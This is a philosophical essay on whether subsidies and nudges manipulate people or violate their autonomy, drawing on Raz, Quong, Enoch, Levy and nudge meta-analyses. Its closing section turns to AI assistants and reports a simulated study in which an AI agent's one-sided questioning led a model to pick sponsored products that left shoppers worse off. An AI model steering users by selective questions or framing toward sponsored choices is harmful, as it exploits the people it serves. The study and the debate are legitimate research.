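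His argument uses a test for manipulation that he adapts from Nozick. In his 2014 replies to critics in *Filozofija i društvo*, Quong defines manipulation as an attempt to subject people to one's will by putting them in a situation that they would rationally like less than a morally acceptable earlier one. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, explains that the manipulator makes the change to get people to choose something they would not otherwise have chosen. The dilemma runs as follows:

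1. People live autonomously only if they have independence.
2. Coercion and manipulation both violate independence.
3. A government that taxes people to make a pursuit cheaper puts them in a situation that they would rationally like less than keeping the money, and does so to get them to take up the pursuit.
4. Such subsidies therefore manipulate people and violate their independence.
5. If Raz forbids government to coerce people into good choices because this violates their independence, he must forbid these subsidies as well.
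6. If he allows the subsidies because they do enough good to outweigh the violation, he must sometimes allow coercion on the same grounds.
7. Raz must therefore give up either the subsidies or his harm principle.

*In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (Colburn 2012) calls this the Perfectionist's Dilemma. Raz already allowed some coercion to protect a person's own autonomy, so a little more for that purpose would not trouble him. It would damage his view if step 6 let government coerce people out of worthless but harmless pastimes.

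Colburn tries to show that coercion is special. On his view, autonomous people are responsible for how their lives go in two senses. They bring it about by their own free choices, and others can fairly hold them to account for the result. Successful coercion always reduces responsibility in at least one of these senses. For example, we don't blame a cashier for handing money to a robber. If Colburn is right, Raz has a reason to reject coercion that need not apply to subsidies.

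Colburn leaves open whether subsidies also reduce responsibility. It is hard to see how a modest subsidy could, since someone who buys a £12 ticket and hates the play cannot reasonably blame the council for the decision to go. But this only shows that subsidies differ from coercion. They could still be manipulative, and whether Quong has shown that they are depends on step 3.

### The price of a theatre ticket

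Suppose each resident of a town has £100 to spend and theatre tickets cost £20. The council taxes everyone £10 and uses the money to cut the price to £12. Someone who buys *n* tickets had 100 − 20*n* pounds left before the scheme and has 90 − 12*n* left after it. They have more left after it only if

90 − 12*n* > 100 − 20*n*, which means that 8*n* > 10, or *n* > 1.25.

Nobody can buy a quarter of a ticket, so only people who go at least twice gain.

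| Tickets bought | Money left before | Money left after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £90 | −£10 |
| 1 | £80 | £78 | −£2 |
| 2 | £60 | £66 | +£6 |
| 3 | £40 | £54 | +£14 |

Each resident pays £10 and the council spends £8 on each ticket, so if it spends exactly what it collects, residents buy an average of 1.25 theatre tickets each. The scheme therefore moves money from residents who buy fewer tickets than that to residents who buy more.

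Nina, for example, would pay up to £15 to see one play this year. Tickets cost £20, so she stays at home and keeps her £100. After the scheme begins, she buys a ticket and has £78 left. Before the scheme, she could have had the same evening and £80 left, and she turned it down. By her own valuation, £78 and an evening worth £15 come to £93, so she is £7 worse off. Anyone else the scheme draws into buying a single ticket is also worse off. They valued the play at less than £20, so they end up with less than £98 in money and enjoyment, and Quong's test fits them exactly.

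Tom would pay up to £18 for each of two plays, so at £20 he also stays at home. After the scheme begins, he sees both and has £66 left. The plays are worth £36 to him, so he has £102 in all and is £2 better off. The subsidy has changed his choice, and he is glad of it. In his replies, Quong argues that citizens must prefer the earlier situation because the scheme reduces the range of ways they can spend their money. But Tom can now see two plays and keep £66, which he could not do before, so step 3 is false of him, though it is true of Nina.

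The council has also probably not manipulated Nina in Raz's sense, because nothing has perverted the way she decides. She knows what the ticket costs and how much she wants to see the play, and buying a ticket is sensible once the £10 has gone. If a voluntary lottery had paid for the subsidy, she would have been offered a cheaper ticket without losing any money, and Kulenović notes that Quong himself accepts that mere offers need not manipulate anyone. Quong's argument depends mostly on the tax, and any unwilling taxpayer could make the same complaint about it as Nina. Quong is still partly right, because Raz also objected to subjecting one person's will to another's, and the council has taken Nina's money partly to steer her.

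This matters less if the council is not trying to steer anyone. Kulenović argues that opera subsidies exist to keep opera available, not to make reluctant people attend. If governments mainly wanted full houses, they would buy tickets and hand them out, but many grants go to music schools and opera houses and do not directly make tickets cheaper. Quong answers that a policy can manipulate people even if the government has the best of motives. That is true, but his own definition of manipulation requires an attempt to subject someone to the government's will. A council that mends a theatre's roof to keep it open is not trying to get Nina to attend. It coerces her by making her pay for the roof, but it does not manipulate her.

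### Whether the earlier situation was fair

Quong's test applies only if the situation before the subsidy was morally acceptable. Raz can deny that it was, a reply Billingham credits to the philosopher Matthew Kramer. If the town has too little to do and, as Raz thought, residents have a duty to help fix this, Nina may owe £10 towards doing so. In that case, she had her full £100 before the subsidy only because she had not paid her share.

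On this view, her fair starting point is £90. If she buys one ticket, she has £78 left at the new price, compared with £70 at the old price. Since 90 − 12*n* is never less than 90 − 20*n*, nobody who buys *n* tickets ends up with less than they were entitled to keep, so the subsidy no longer counts as manipulation under Quong's test.

The reply depends on four assumptions. The first is that people have such duties, which a libertarian would deny. The second is that the town needs the government's help. Billingham accepts that if residents would have an adequate range of options without the subsidy, the earlier situation was acceptable and the subsidy is manipulative. The third is that the tax is no more than people owe. If £4 each would be enough, they were entitled to keep the other £6. The fourth is that a theatre is a reasonable way to provide what is missing, which it would not be in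 a town with six theatres and no library.

Quong assumes the opposite, that everyone already has a fair share of resources and may spend it as they like. Billingham is right that this begs the question against Raz, but a perfectionist who asserted the duty without argument would beg the question against Quong. On Quong's test, we have to decide what people owe one another before we can tell whether a subsidy manipulates them.

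Quong's definition is a poor test of manipulation in other cases because it requires the earlier situation to have been acceptable. Suppose a town owes its residents a theatre, builds one, and fills it by playing on lonely people's fear of being left out. This is obviously manipulation, but the definition doesn't count it because the residents' earlier situation, without the theatre, was not acceptable. The baseline reply can justify the tax and the lower ticket price, but not every method of selling the tickets.

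### Paternalism as an insult

Waldron also thought that governments insult people when they change prices on purpose to influence them. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that this "treats the agent as someone incapable of making independent moral decisions". Quong bases a similar objection on a definition of paternalism, which he gives in *Filozofija i društvo*. One person treats another paternalistically if two things are true:

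1. The first person is trying to improve the other's welfare, interests or values in some decision or situation that the other faces.
2. The first person acts partly from a negative judgment about the other's ability to handle it well, even with the relevant information.

Paternalism in this sense need not involve coercion. In one of Quong's examples, which Billingham retells, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes his conference paper that day, because she expects that he will otherwise watch football. He is free to refuse, but she is still managing his weakness of will for him.

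Quong asks perfectionists why government needs to do anything once everyone has a fair share of rights and money, since people who value the theatre can then buy tickets. If perfectionists answer that people will not choose well unless tickets are cheaper, Quong says they are judging people incapable of running their own lives. He thinks this is inconsistent with treating citizens as free and equal, which includes treating them as able to form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. He told Marshall that strong enough reasons can outweigh this wrong, and that it does not apply to young children.

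Kramer replies that a subsidy reflects a judgment about what people are inclined to do, not what they are capable of. Shopkeepers make the same kind of judgment whenever they set a price. Billingham rejects this because shopkeepers set prices for their own benefit, while the council acts for the residents' benefit and assumes they would otherwise choose worse. Quong objects to that assumption, whether it concerns the residents' abilities or their inclinations.

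A better reply is that real societies are far from giving everyone a fair share. Kulenović points out that without subsidies many people could not afford opera. Quong answers that the obvious remedy is to give poorer people the money. If a council owes a family £200 and gives them theatre vouchers because it thinks they would spend the cash badly, the family has good reason to feel insulted. This is a strong objection to vouchers, but it holds only if people with enough cash could buy whatever the subsidy provides.

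Some philosophers question whether such paternalism is always wrong. According to Billingham, Chris Mills argues that Quong's account of the wrong depends on Rawls's theory of what about citizens deserves respect. If it is mainly their capacity for autonomy, paternalism that protects this capacity may not be wrong. Quong objects that this relies on a controversial idea of the good life. Raz would agree that it does, but he rejected state neutrality, so he would not see that as a fault.

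### What people cannot buy on their own

The most promising reply to the charge of insult concerns public goods, which economists define as goods that people can enjoy whether or not they pay, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Clean air is the usual example. Sensible people may each pay too little for such goods because each can benefit from what the others pay, so a government that taxes them to clean the air is not treating anyone as foolish.

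Quong accepts this argument but thinks it rarely applies to what perfectionists want to subsidise. A theatre can turn away people without tickets, and a council can fence a park and charge for entry. Kulenović responds with the case of Amy, who pays to hear Bruce Springsteen and never goes to the opera, although she thinks opera is valuable too. Her time and money are limited. If opera has too few paying fans, it will die out, even in a society where everyone has a fair income. Quong suggested that opera lovers could ask people like Amy for donations. But then opera would depend on how well one generation of fans raised money, and if they failed, later generations would never hear it live.

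Billingham adds that even if a theatre can exclude people from its seats, nobody can exclude them from the benefit of living in a town with a wide range of options. Suppose a town has 5,000 residents, and its theatre costs £50,000 a year to run but sells only £20,000 worth of tickets, leaving a shortfall of £30,000, or £6 a resident. Suppose every resident would pay up to £15 a year to keep the theatre open, in case they or their children ever want to go. A compulsory charge of £6 would leave each resident £9 better off. But if the theatre asks for donations, one person's £6 will almost certainly not decide whether it survives, so each resident has a reason to keep the money and hope that the others give. The theatre could close even though nobody had made a mistake about their own good.

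The same reasoning helps answer the charge of manipulation. Nina was £7 worse off when the only effect of the scheme was a cheaper ticket. If the theatre would otherwise have closed, and having one in town is worth £15 a year to her, she is £8 better off with the scheme. She then prefers the situation the council has created, so Quong's test for manipulation is not met.

These figures are for a town where everyone wants the theatre to survive. In a real town, some people would not care, and they would lose money. They would have a complaint as taxpayers but little reason to feel insulted, because the council is not arguing that they have made a mistake. The council also needs evidence that most people value the theatre, and should not assume they do just because the councillors like it.

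Quong expects real cases to be very rare, while Kramer thinks there are many. Billingham describes Kramer's example of a government that pays for a festival to encourage fellowship among citizens. Charging for entry would defeat the purpose, because people would meet there as customers. Kulenović similarly argues that when citizens pay for a park through their taxes, they declare it a common good. Quong replies that this declaration would be needed only if people would not support the park on their own, so it still reflects a negative judgment about their choices. The theatre example shows that this does not follow, because a council can expect a theatre to close without thinking that any resident has chosen badly.

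Quong concedes that government can avoid paternalism by promoting excellence for its own sake. A council might fund a string quartet because it thinks superb playing ought to exist, whether or not this improves anyone's life. He doubts that many perfectionists have only this aim, and he is probably right, since most of them also hope that people will benefit from what is funded.

### Ethical independence and equal status

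The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people have a right to ethical independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that nobody can escape the influence of other people's examples and opinions about how to live, but he thought this influence should arise "organically by the decisions of millions of people", and that political majorities should not impose it. The perfectionist George Sher points out that governments affect people's preferences and incentives whatever they do. This does not fully answer Dworkin, who objects to governments doing so deliberately to favour some ways of life.

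Dworkin's right would not rule out everything a perfectionist might do. The Encyclopedia distinguishes measures that help people make their own decisions from measures that encourage particular pursuits. A council could teach teenagers how to manage money without telling them what to spend it on. Subsidising theatre tickets is more suspect, at least if the council does it because it thinks theatre is better than television.

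Dworkin also objected on grounds of equality. He thought that if people start with equal shares, treating them with equal concern means letting their own purchases decide where resources go. The ticket scheme departs from this, because it takes £10 from a resident who stays at home and leaves someone who sees three plays £14 better off. Moked asks why equal concern should mean this, when it could mean treating everyone in accordance with every moral consideration that applies to them, including what makes a life good. That is a fair question, but the resident who stays at home could still ask why the council's concern for everyone's good has cost them £10 and given them nothing they want.

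Perfectionists reply that the right to ethical independence is an exaggerated version of a narrower right. People have a right to make the important decisions that shape their lives, such as whom to marry and what work to do, and governments must respect it. But this right does not rule out every official attempt to promote good pursuits, and a subsidy that makes a ticket slightly cheaper hardly stops anyone from making those decisions.

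Defenders of subsidies also deny that treating people as fallible insults them. Everyone makes mistakes, including about justice. A government that enforces a tax law on someone who sincerely thinks it unjust presumes that the person is mistaken, but does not deny that they have a sense of justice or are an equal citizen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same is true when a government supports valuable pursuits over worthless ones.

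This is a good reply to the claim that all perfectionist subsidies deny people equal status. But a society has to settle disputes about justice because mistakes about it affect other people, while mistakes about how to spend an evening mostly affect the person who makes them. The comparison shows that a government can presume people are mistaken without insulting them, but it doesn't show that the council is entitled to correct mistakes about how to spend an evening.

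Whether a subsidy is insulting also depends on how the council presents it and whom it is for. If the council offers cheap tickets to everyone and says that many people enjoy plays once they try them, few residents will feel looked down on. Residents of a housing estate would be more likely to feel that way if the council offered the tickets only to them because councillors thought they watched too much television.

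Disapproval also hurts more when it concerns something central to a person's identity. Some neutralists think that respecting people requires the state to respect their reasonable convictions about how to live, at least when those convictions are part of their sense of who they are. This view clearly protects many religious commitments, though it hardly protects occasional slot machine play. Moked opposes subsidising one religion or taxing another, even if the sums are too small to coerce anyone. Citizens may take official disapproval of their faith as a grave insult, and governments that favour one religion have often encouraged intimidation of the others.

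### Which subsidies survive

The theatre subsidy is easiest to defend in a town that would otherwise offer too few good options, if the tax is no more than residents owe. It is also defensible if residents value having a theatre but would each leave it to the others to pay. The council doesn't have to assume in either case that anyone chooses badly. The discount also doesn't distort people's decisions, since they can see it and easily refuse it.

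A subsidy meant only to get people to spend their evenings better is harder to justify in a town that already has plenty to do. It is paternalistic by Quong's definition and leaves people like Nina worse off. As long as it is open and modest, it is still very different from hypnosis or deception, and the insult is slight. Raz's main difficulty is with the tax, as it was with the second concert hall. If donations or a lottery paid for the tickets, Quong's charge of manipulation would fail and only the mild paternalism would remain.

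Other schemes are objectionable even if they promote something valuable. A council should not give people vouchers in place of money it owes them, use incentives that exploit their weaknesses, or put a price on their religion.

Taxes that discourage bad pastimes are harder to justify than subsidies for good ones. Suppose a council taxes slot machines so that people will play less. Every player who quits or plays less because of the tax would have preferred the old price, unless they wanted help to stop, so Quong's test applies to nearly all of them. The baseline reply is also weaker here, because a duty to provide good options does not by itself require making bad ones more expensive. But if the town badly needs somewhere else for people to go in the evenings, the council could defend a small tax on the machines as a way to pay for it.

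## Nudges by default, order and framing

A subsidy changes a price, but a council could also fill its theatre without changing the price, for instance by listing it first among things to do, or by adding a season ticket to every library membership unless the member unticks a box. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such measures nudges in their 2008 book *Nudge*. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) quotes a definition of a nudge as something that predictably alters what people do "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives".

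Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, uses the two standard examples. In the first, many people save too little for retirement and most stick with the default, so an employer enrols all new staff in a pension plan and lets anyone leave by ticking a box. In the second, people tend to take the food at eye level, so a cafeteria owner puts the salads there and the chips lower down, where they are still easy to find.

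The employer doubling every contribution would be an incentive, because it would give staff a new reason to save. A leaflet about what pensioners live on would be information. A class on how to compare pension funds would be a boost, which improves people's own ability to decide. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, describes work of this kind, such as teaching people to think about risks in absolute numbers. He objects to justifying nudges by people's supposed irrationality, though not to nudges themselves. He argues that this justification blames individual minds for social problems and ignores the institutions that take advantage of people.

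The borders are less clear than these examples suggest. Thaler and Sunstein called it a nudge to tell people how many of their neighbours pay their taxes, but Parmer would call that information. Thaler and Sunstein also counted smiling and frowning faces on energy bills as nudges, though these partly inform people and partly affect their feelings. Parmer suspects that nudges and boosts could be the same kind of influence, because both may work through the same mental shortcuts.

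### How the shortcuts work

Psychologists call these shortcuts heuristics, which are rules for deciding based on a few considerations instead of all of them. Someone who cannot make sense of the pension options may follow the rule "if you don't know enough to choose, do nothing", which leaves them with the default. Position works through a different rule, "take the first thing that is good enough". An office worker who passes a bowl of apples at the cafeteria entrance may take one and never reach the cookies.

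Framing changes the description and leaves the facts alone, as when a surgeon quotes survival rates instead of death rates.

Parmer separates three things that people conflate when they use the word "nudge". A nudge is a feature of the situation that makes it possible to use some heuristic. It acts on a person only if that person starts to use the heuristic, and it succeeds only if they then do what the heuristic recommends. For example, when a pension plan enrols new employees by default, an employee who already knows which pension she wants never starts to use the heuristic of keeping the default. Another might be inclined to leave the form alone, but then remember that he has debts to pay off first and opt out.

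*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, reports that people are susceptible to nudges whether they decide automatically or deliberately, and whether or not anyone tells them about the nudge. This counts against Thaler and Sunstein's assumption that nudges work on fast, automatic thinking and bypass slow, careful thinking. The effect of a nudge depends instead on whether people already wanted the option. If that is right, a default that enrolls people in a savings plan should work much better on those who have been meaning to save than on those who would rather have the cash.

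### How large the effects are

The largest recent review of nudging, by Mertens and colleagues, pooled over 440 results from more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, borrows a comparison with IQ, where an effect of this size would add about six and a half points.

But researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so the average effect in published studies can be far too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction for this bias, once with all the results and once with only the most precise result from each study. "Structure" nudges change how a choice is set up, for example by setting a default. "Information" nudges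 change how facts are presented, and "assistance" nudges include reminders.

| Kind of nudge | Average before correction | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues found evidence that information and assistance nudges have an average effect of zero. For structure nudges the evidence is undecided, and the average could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.4. They also found that effects vary a lot between nudges, so some may work well even if the average one does not. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues corrected the data differently in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022). Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that they also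 got an average of about zero.

A better way to avoid publication bias is to find a set of trials that includes the failures. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of two American "nudge units", which test nudges for federal and local government. They compared 126 of the units' randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. On average, the academic nudges raised take-up of the encouraged behaviour by 8.7 percentage points, and the government ones by 1.4.

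The journals' trials were much smaller. In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) put the typical group at 484 people, against 10,006 for the nudge units. A small trial can detect only a large effect, so the small trials that get published tend to be the ones that found large effects, sometimes by luck. In the published version, they estimate that selective publication explains about 70 per cent of the gap in effects. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. The academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails.

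The 1.4-point figure is weak evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default, and the nudge units could seldom change defaults anyway. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) puts the average effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations, but this estimate is based on only 14 results, and its margin of error runs from 0.17 to 1.00. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes an analysis that combined 14 earlier reviews, with over 1,600 studies and some 30 million people. After correction for publication bias, the average effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero.

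The blog Data Colada argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless. That seems right for deciding whether a particular employer should enrol its staff in a pension, because a postcard asking people to repair their homes has very little in common with a box that someone must tick to stop saving. The averages are still useful as evidence against the assumption, whether hopeful or fearful, that officials can steer people wherever they like by rearranging a form.

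### Whether nudging is unavoidable

Sunstein's best-known defence of nudging is that no arrangement of choices is neutral. Some food has to be at eye level, and a pension scheme needs a default for people who never return the form. If a cafeteria owner doesn't choose the layout, what people eat will still be influenced by chance or by the companies that sell crisps.

Nudging can be avoided because, although Sunstein is right that something will always influence the choice, the influence doesn't have to favor one option. An employer can refuse to process a new contract until the employee has ticked either "yes" or "no" to the pension, so that there is no default. Parmer describes a cafeteria with an open floor plan, where every kind of food is clearly marked and equally easy to reach from the entrance.

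Sher similarly argues that governments shape people's preferences whatever they do. As Wall explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sher concludes from this that a government "will not further diminish autonomy simply by producing these effects intentionally".

This conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that the effects are unavoidable. A teacher has to seat some pupils at the back, where they will learn a little less, but it is still wrong to put a child there because the teacher dislikes the parents. Intention matters especially to Raz's independence condition, which concerns people's relations with one another. If the salads are at eye level because the chip fryer has to go on the lower shelf, nobody is trying to direct the diner's choices. Enoch thinks the same arrangement reduces the diner's autonomy more when the owner chose it to influence what people eat.

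Wall offers a stronger argument for government action. Without intervention, social pressures may be bad for autonomy, and a well-designed policy could cancel some of them. If a snack company pays to have its crisps beside the till, where hungry people wait, moving the crisps may help diners respond to the reasons they have. This argument supports removing a pressure more than adding an opposing one. Enoch says that a government that fully respected people's autonomy would respond to manipulative advertising by exposing its tricks and explaining how to resist them. A nudge against the advertising might still be justified, but it would be second best.

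### Enoch and the broken "because"

The pension default is not coercive, and an employer can be completely open about it, so it is hard to say what, if anything, is wrong with it. Enoch tries to show the problem through the example of a couple planning a holiday. One partner knows the other is more agreeable after a good meal, so he waits until after dinner to raise the subject and gets the destination he wanted. Doing this once may not seem serious, but a relationship would lack something if almost every conversation went this way.

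Enoch divides autonomy into two values, sovereignty, which is having the final say over what one does, and non-alienation, which is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to dessert has sovereignty, but his choice goes against what he cares about. If his son takes the dessert away despite his protests, his evening fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the final say. Similarly, a willing slave does work that suits him, but someone else is in command.

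The puzzle is that a nudged person can keep his sovereignty and avoid alienation, yet be less than fully autonomous. Enoch imagines a diner who is deeply committed to keeping kosher but has a weakness for bacon. A cafeteria owner who knows this puts the bacon well away from eye level, and the diner doesn't take any. He keeps his sovereignty because he could have had the bacon at no extra cost, and he isn't alienated from what he did because it fits his religious commitments. But he is less autonomous than he would have been if he had looked straight at the bacon and walked past it.

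Enoch solves the puzzle by comparing the diner to an archer. A skilled archer might shoot well and hit the bullseye only because of a lucky gust of wind. The archer has the skill and the hit, but the shot is less of an achievement than it would have been if the arrow had hit because of the skill. Some philosophers explain knowledge in the same way, as believing the truth because one has thought well. Enoch's argument about nudges runs as follows:

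1. A fully autonomous choice has sovereignty and non-alienation.
2. It must also fit the person's commitments because the person was in control.
3. When a nudge works, we cannot properly explain why the choice fits the person's commitments without mentioning the nudge.
4. The nudge therefore breaks the "because" between the two values.
5. The choice is therefore less than fully autonomous, even if it has both sovereignty and non-alienation.

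The "because" in step 2 refers to what explains a choice, not to everything that caused it. The diner would not exist if his parents hadn't met, but their meeting doesn't explain why he left the bacon. Autonomy also comes in degrees. An employer who deliberately uses a deep, trustworthy voice while giving people excellent reasons to save is mostly persuading them and nudging them a little. On this view, a lecturer who tells jokes to keep the class awake also slightly reduces the students' autonomy, and Enoch accepts that life without such influences would be hard to imagine and perhaps unpleasant.

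Enoch thinks that a nudge with a larger effect takes away more autonomy, because it explains more of what people do. This is hard to apply to the results from the nudge units, where about 17.2 per cent of people in the comparison groups did what the nudge encouraged without receiving it. Of 1,000 people who did receive it, we would therefore expect 172 to act anyway and about 14 more to act because of the nudge, assuming it put nobody off. The nudge may explain nearly all of what those 14 did, but it made no difference to the 172. Enoch replies that nobody can tell which group they belong to, so all 186 lose the chance to know that they did it themselves. That loss matters to someone trying to resist bacon, but hardly to someone who has remembered to book a dentist appointment.

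Dung points out that many other objections to nudging are just as strong when its effects are small. Officials who hide what they are doing, or impose values that citizens reject, are not excused because the nudge hardly worked. But smaller effects also mean smaller benefits, so Dung concludes that weak nudges are harder to justify than strong ones.

One weakness of Enoch's account is that what counts as a good explanation depends on what people already take for granted. Enoch admits that if everyone assumed nudging was going on everywhere, we might no longer need to mention a nudge to explain what somebody did. Constant nudging would then seem to reduce autonomy less than an occasional nudge, which is surely backwards. He suggests that only some contexts should count, but says he is not sure exactly how to pick them out.

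The second weakness is that the argument seems to count against giving people information too. If a waiter tells the diner that the soup contains bacon, and he orders something else, we cannot explain his choice without mentioning what the waiter said. Enoch does not want to say that the waiter has reduced the diner's autonomy. He replies that information feeds into a person's reasoning, whereas nudges arguably bypass it. This is plausible, but it means the broken "because" does not by itself show what is wrong with nudges. We also have to know whether nudges bypass reasoning, which some philosophers deny.

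### Levy on nudges as reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in The Philosophers' Magazine that the supposed biases nudges rely on are ways of reasoning. He thinks both friends and critics of nudging misunderstand the mind, since they agree that nudges exploit irrational biases and disagree only about whether this is acceptable. He takes reasoning to be responding appropriately to information, which fast, unconscious processes often do very well. Someone who jumps away from a long thin shape on the path is responding sensibly to the chance that it is a snake, and expert handball players choose worse moves when they have time to think.

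On this view, people who stick with a default are often taking advice. There is evidence that they treat the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, and an employee who knows little about pensions has good reason to follow one. Frames also carry information. A surgeon who stresses the survival rate, for example, is hinting that the operation is worth having. Even the small advantage candidates get from being listed first on a ballot comes mainly from voters who know little about the candidates or hardly care which one wins.

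Levy does not think every nudge is respectful, since people can mislead others with a nudge just as they can with an argument. He gives the example of an invalid syllogism that many people accept because its conclusion is true: all elephants have big ears, Dumbo has big ears, so Dumbo is an elephant. Nobody concludes from such cases that arguing is manipulative in general. Levy judges an influence by whether it gives people the kind of information their minds are built to use.

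Levy's argument is a good defence of the honest pension default, but it covers fewer nudges than Levy suggests. A default is a reason to save only if the person who set it was trying to help. An employer who chose the default fund because it paid the employer the highest commission would still signal to employees that the fund was good for them, and that signal would be false. Parmer has a similar worry about tobacco advertisements, which can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, even though that fact is no reason to buy cigarettes.

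Some people also stay with a default because they never get round to changing it, rather than because they take it as advice. Suppose an employer announced that it had assigned staff to pension plans by lottery. Anyone who had stayed in their plan only because they took it as a recommendation should then feel free to switch. If most staff still stayed, inertia would be a better explanation. The council's weekly music class probably relies on both inertia and implied advice. Some residents may think the council knows of a good class, while others haven't got round to dealing with the form.

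### Parmer's grocer

Parmer agrees with much of this but asks for more detail about what good reasoning requires. People who reason well follow good rules, and they can set a rule aside when they see a reason to. We normally believe experts, for example, but not an expert on smoking whose salary comes from a cigarette company. If a nudge leads people to use a rule of thumb, Parmer thinks they can still be reasoning well as long as it meets three conditions:

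- The rule is a good one to use in that situation.
- Using it involves the person's own view of what matters, as when a diner judges that an apple is good enough.
- The person can stop using it on seeing a better reason, or a reason to distrust it.

The first condition is easier to meet than it may seem. Nobody has the time or memory to weigh every consideration about every purchase, so a rule that ignores most of them can still be the best one available. Only empirical research can show whether nudges meet the third condition, and Parmer knew of no study that had tested it directly. If it turned out that people's own judgment could not override a nudge, the worry about autonomy would be much more serious.

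But a nudge can meet all three conditions and still be manipulative. Parmer's example is a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough, which is a sensible way to choose, and they could easily walk on. The grocer's plan works because his customers reason normally and have no particular wish to stop themselves. They go home with worse snacks so that he can make more money.

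Raz described manipulation in two ways, as perverting how a person decides and as subjecting one person's will to another's. The grocer seems to do the second without the first. If that is possible, independence requires more than good reasoning, because other people can use someone's reasoning for their own ends without impairing it.

The three accounts have different implications for Raz. If Enoch is right, every effective, deliberate nudge takes away a little autonomy. A follower of Raz would have to treat independence as a matter of degree, since otherwise the lecturer's jokes would violate it. If Levy is right, an honest nudge threatens independence no more than honest advice does. If Parmer is right, we also have to ask whose purposes the nudge serves. That question seems the most useful for Raz because it distinguishes the grocer from an employer who wants staff to have enough to live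 on, although both rely on the same kind of shortcut.

It also counts against many perfectionist nudges. The kosher diner is an unusually favourable case because the owner helps him keep a commitment he already has. A council that enrols people in a music class because music is valuable may be nudging someone who has thought about it and prefers quiet evenings at home. If she ends up in the class through inertia, her evenings no longer fit her own commitments, and the council's idea of a good life explains how she spends them. If the council had subsidised the class instead, she would have joined only if she wanted to.

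### Openness, easy refusal and consent

Defenders of nudging usually reply by pointing to three safeguards, each of which does something different: nudges can be open, they can be easy to refuse, and people can agree to them.

Openness helps most against people like the grocer. If a sign by the door said that the nearest snacks were the most profitable ones, customers would have a reason to ignore where the snacks were placed. Openness also helps people judge whether a default is good advice. Enoch imagines a cafeteria with a notice at the entrance explaining that the salads are at eye level and the plates are small. A diner who reads it and goes in has partly chosen the influence, so less autonomy is lost, but Enoch thinks it would still be better to choose the salad for its own sake. The finding that disclosure doesn't weaken nudges suggests that officials can be honest about a nudge without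 losing its effect. It is less reassuring about independence, because people may approve of the nudge, or knowing about it may not help them resist.

A nudge that is easy to refuse is not coercive, so Raz's harm principle does not apply to it. But being easy to refuse does not answer Enoch's objection, because the diner could always have taken the bacon, or Parmer's, because the grocer's customers could always have walked on. If refusing were difficult, the nudge would also put sovereignty at risk.

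Consent does the most to make a nudge permissible. Enoch leaves his chocolate in the department office so that he will eat less of it. He admits it would be more of an achievement to keep it on his desk and eat it in moderation, but nobody has wronged him. He thinks a nudge wrongs someone only if the people involved owe each other something better, and what they owe depends on their relationship. Many nudges that people know about and have agreed to are therefore not wrong.

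In a companion draft on autonomy and belief, Enoch goes further and says that letting someone else choose his retirement plan can be an exercise of autonomy, since all that matters to him about the plan is that it is a good one. Delegating the choice seems to restore even the broken link between a person's decision and the outcome. An employee who asks her employer to put her in a sensible plan has a decent pension because she decided to leave the choice to someone who knew more.

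Employers that enrol people automatically usually don't ask for their consent first. A vote in favour of a nudge does not give the consent of those who lost the vote, though some defenders say that citizens can consent to nudges this way. Silence does not give consent either. An employee who never opened the enrolment letter has not agreed to anything, although one who read it and was happy to leave things as they were has come close to consenting.

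## Defaults, rankings and framing in AI assistants

AI assistants can use the same defaults, rankings and frames as employers and cafeteria owners, but they can also tailor them to one person and change them mid-conversation. When an employer enrols its staff in a pension, they all get the same letter, so they can discuss the scheme and complain together if it is bad. Someone who asks an assistant for advice gets a private answer and seldom knows what it leaves out.

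### Where an assistant steers

Suppose Leah usually spends her evenings watching videos, and asks an assistant what to do tonight. The assistant can mention only a few of her hundreds of options, and it has to choose which to list first and how to describe each one. It could call the same evening a "cosy night in" or "another night in front of a screen". If it has access to her accounts, it can also book a ticket or start a video, and whatever it does unless she stops it becomes the default. If it remembers earlier conversations, it can bring up the drawing she enjoyed at school or the weekend when she felt lonely. Timing matters too, because she is on the bus at six o'clock and on the sofa by nine.

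An assistant can steer people by asking questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulated shop in which an AI agent questioned simulated shoppers before a language model picked a product for them. The model picked the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases after neutral questions and in 28 of 40 after one-sided questions. All 12 of the extra sales left the shopper with a worse product. The study shows that the method can work, but it included no human shoppers, so it does not measure how well the method works on people.

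### What differs from a cafeteria

A diner can walk along the counter and find the chips. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a language model's recommendations have no shelf, search ranking or inventory behind them to inspect. A company that suspects assistants leave out its brand can send them hundreds of test questions and study the answers, but Leah sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

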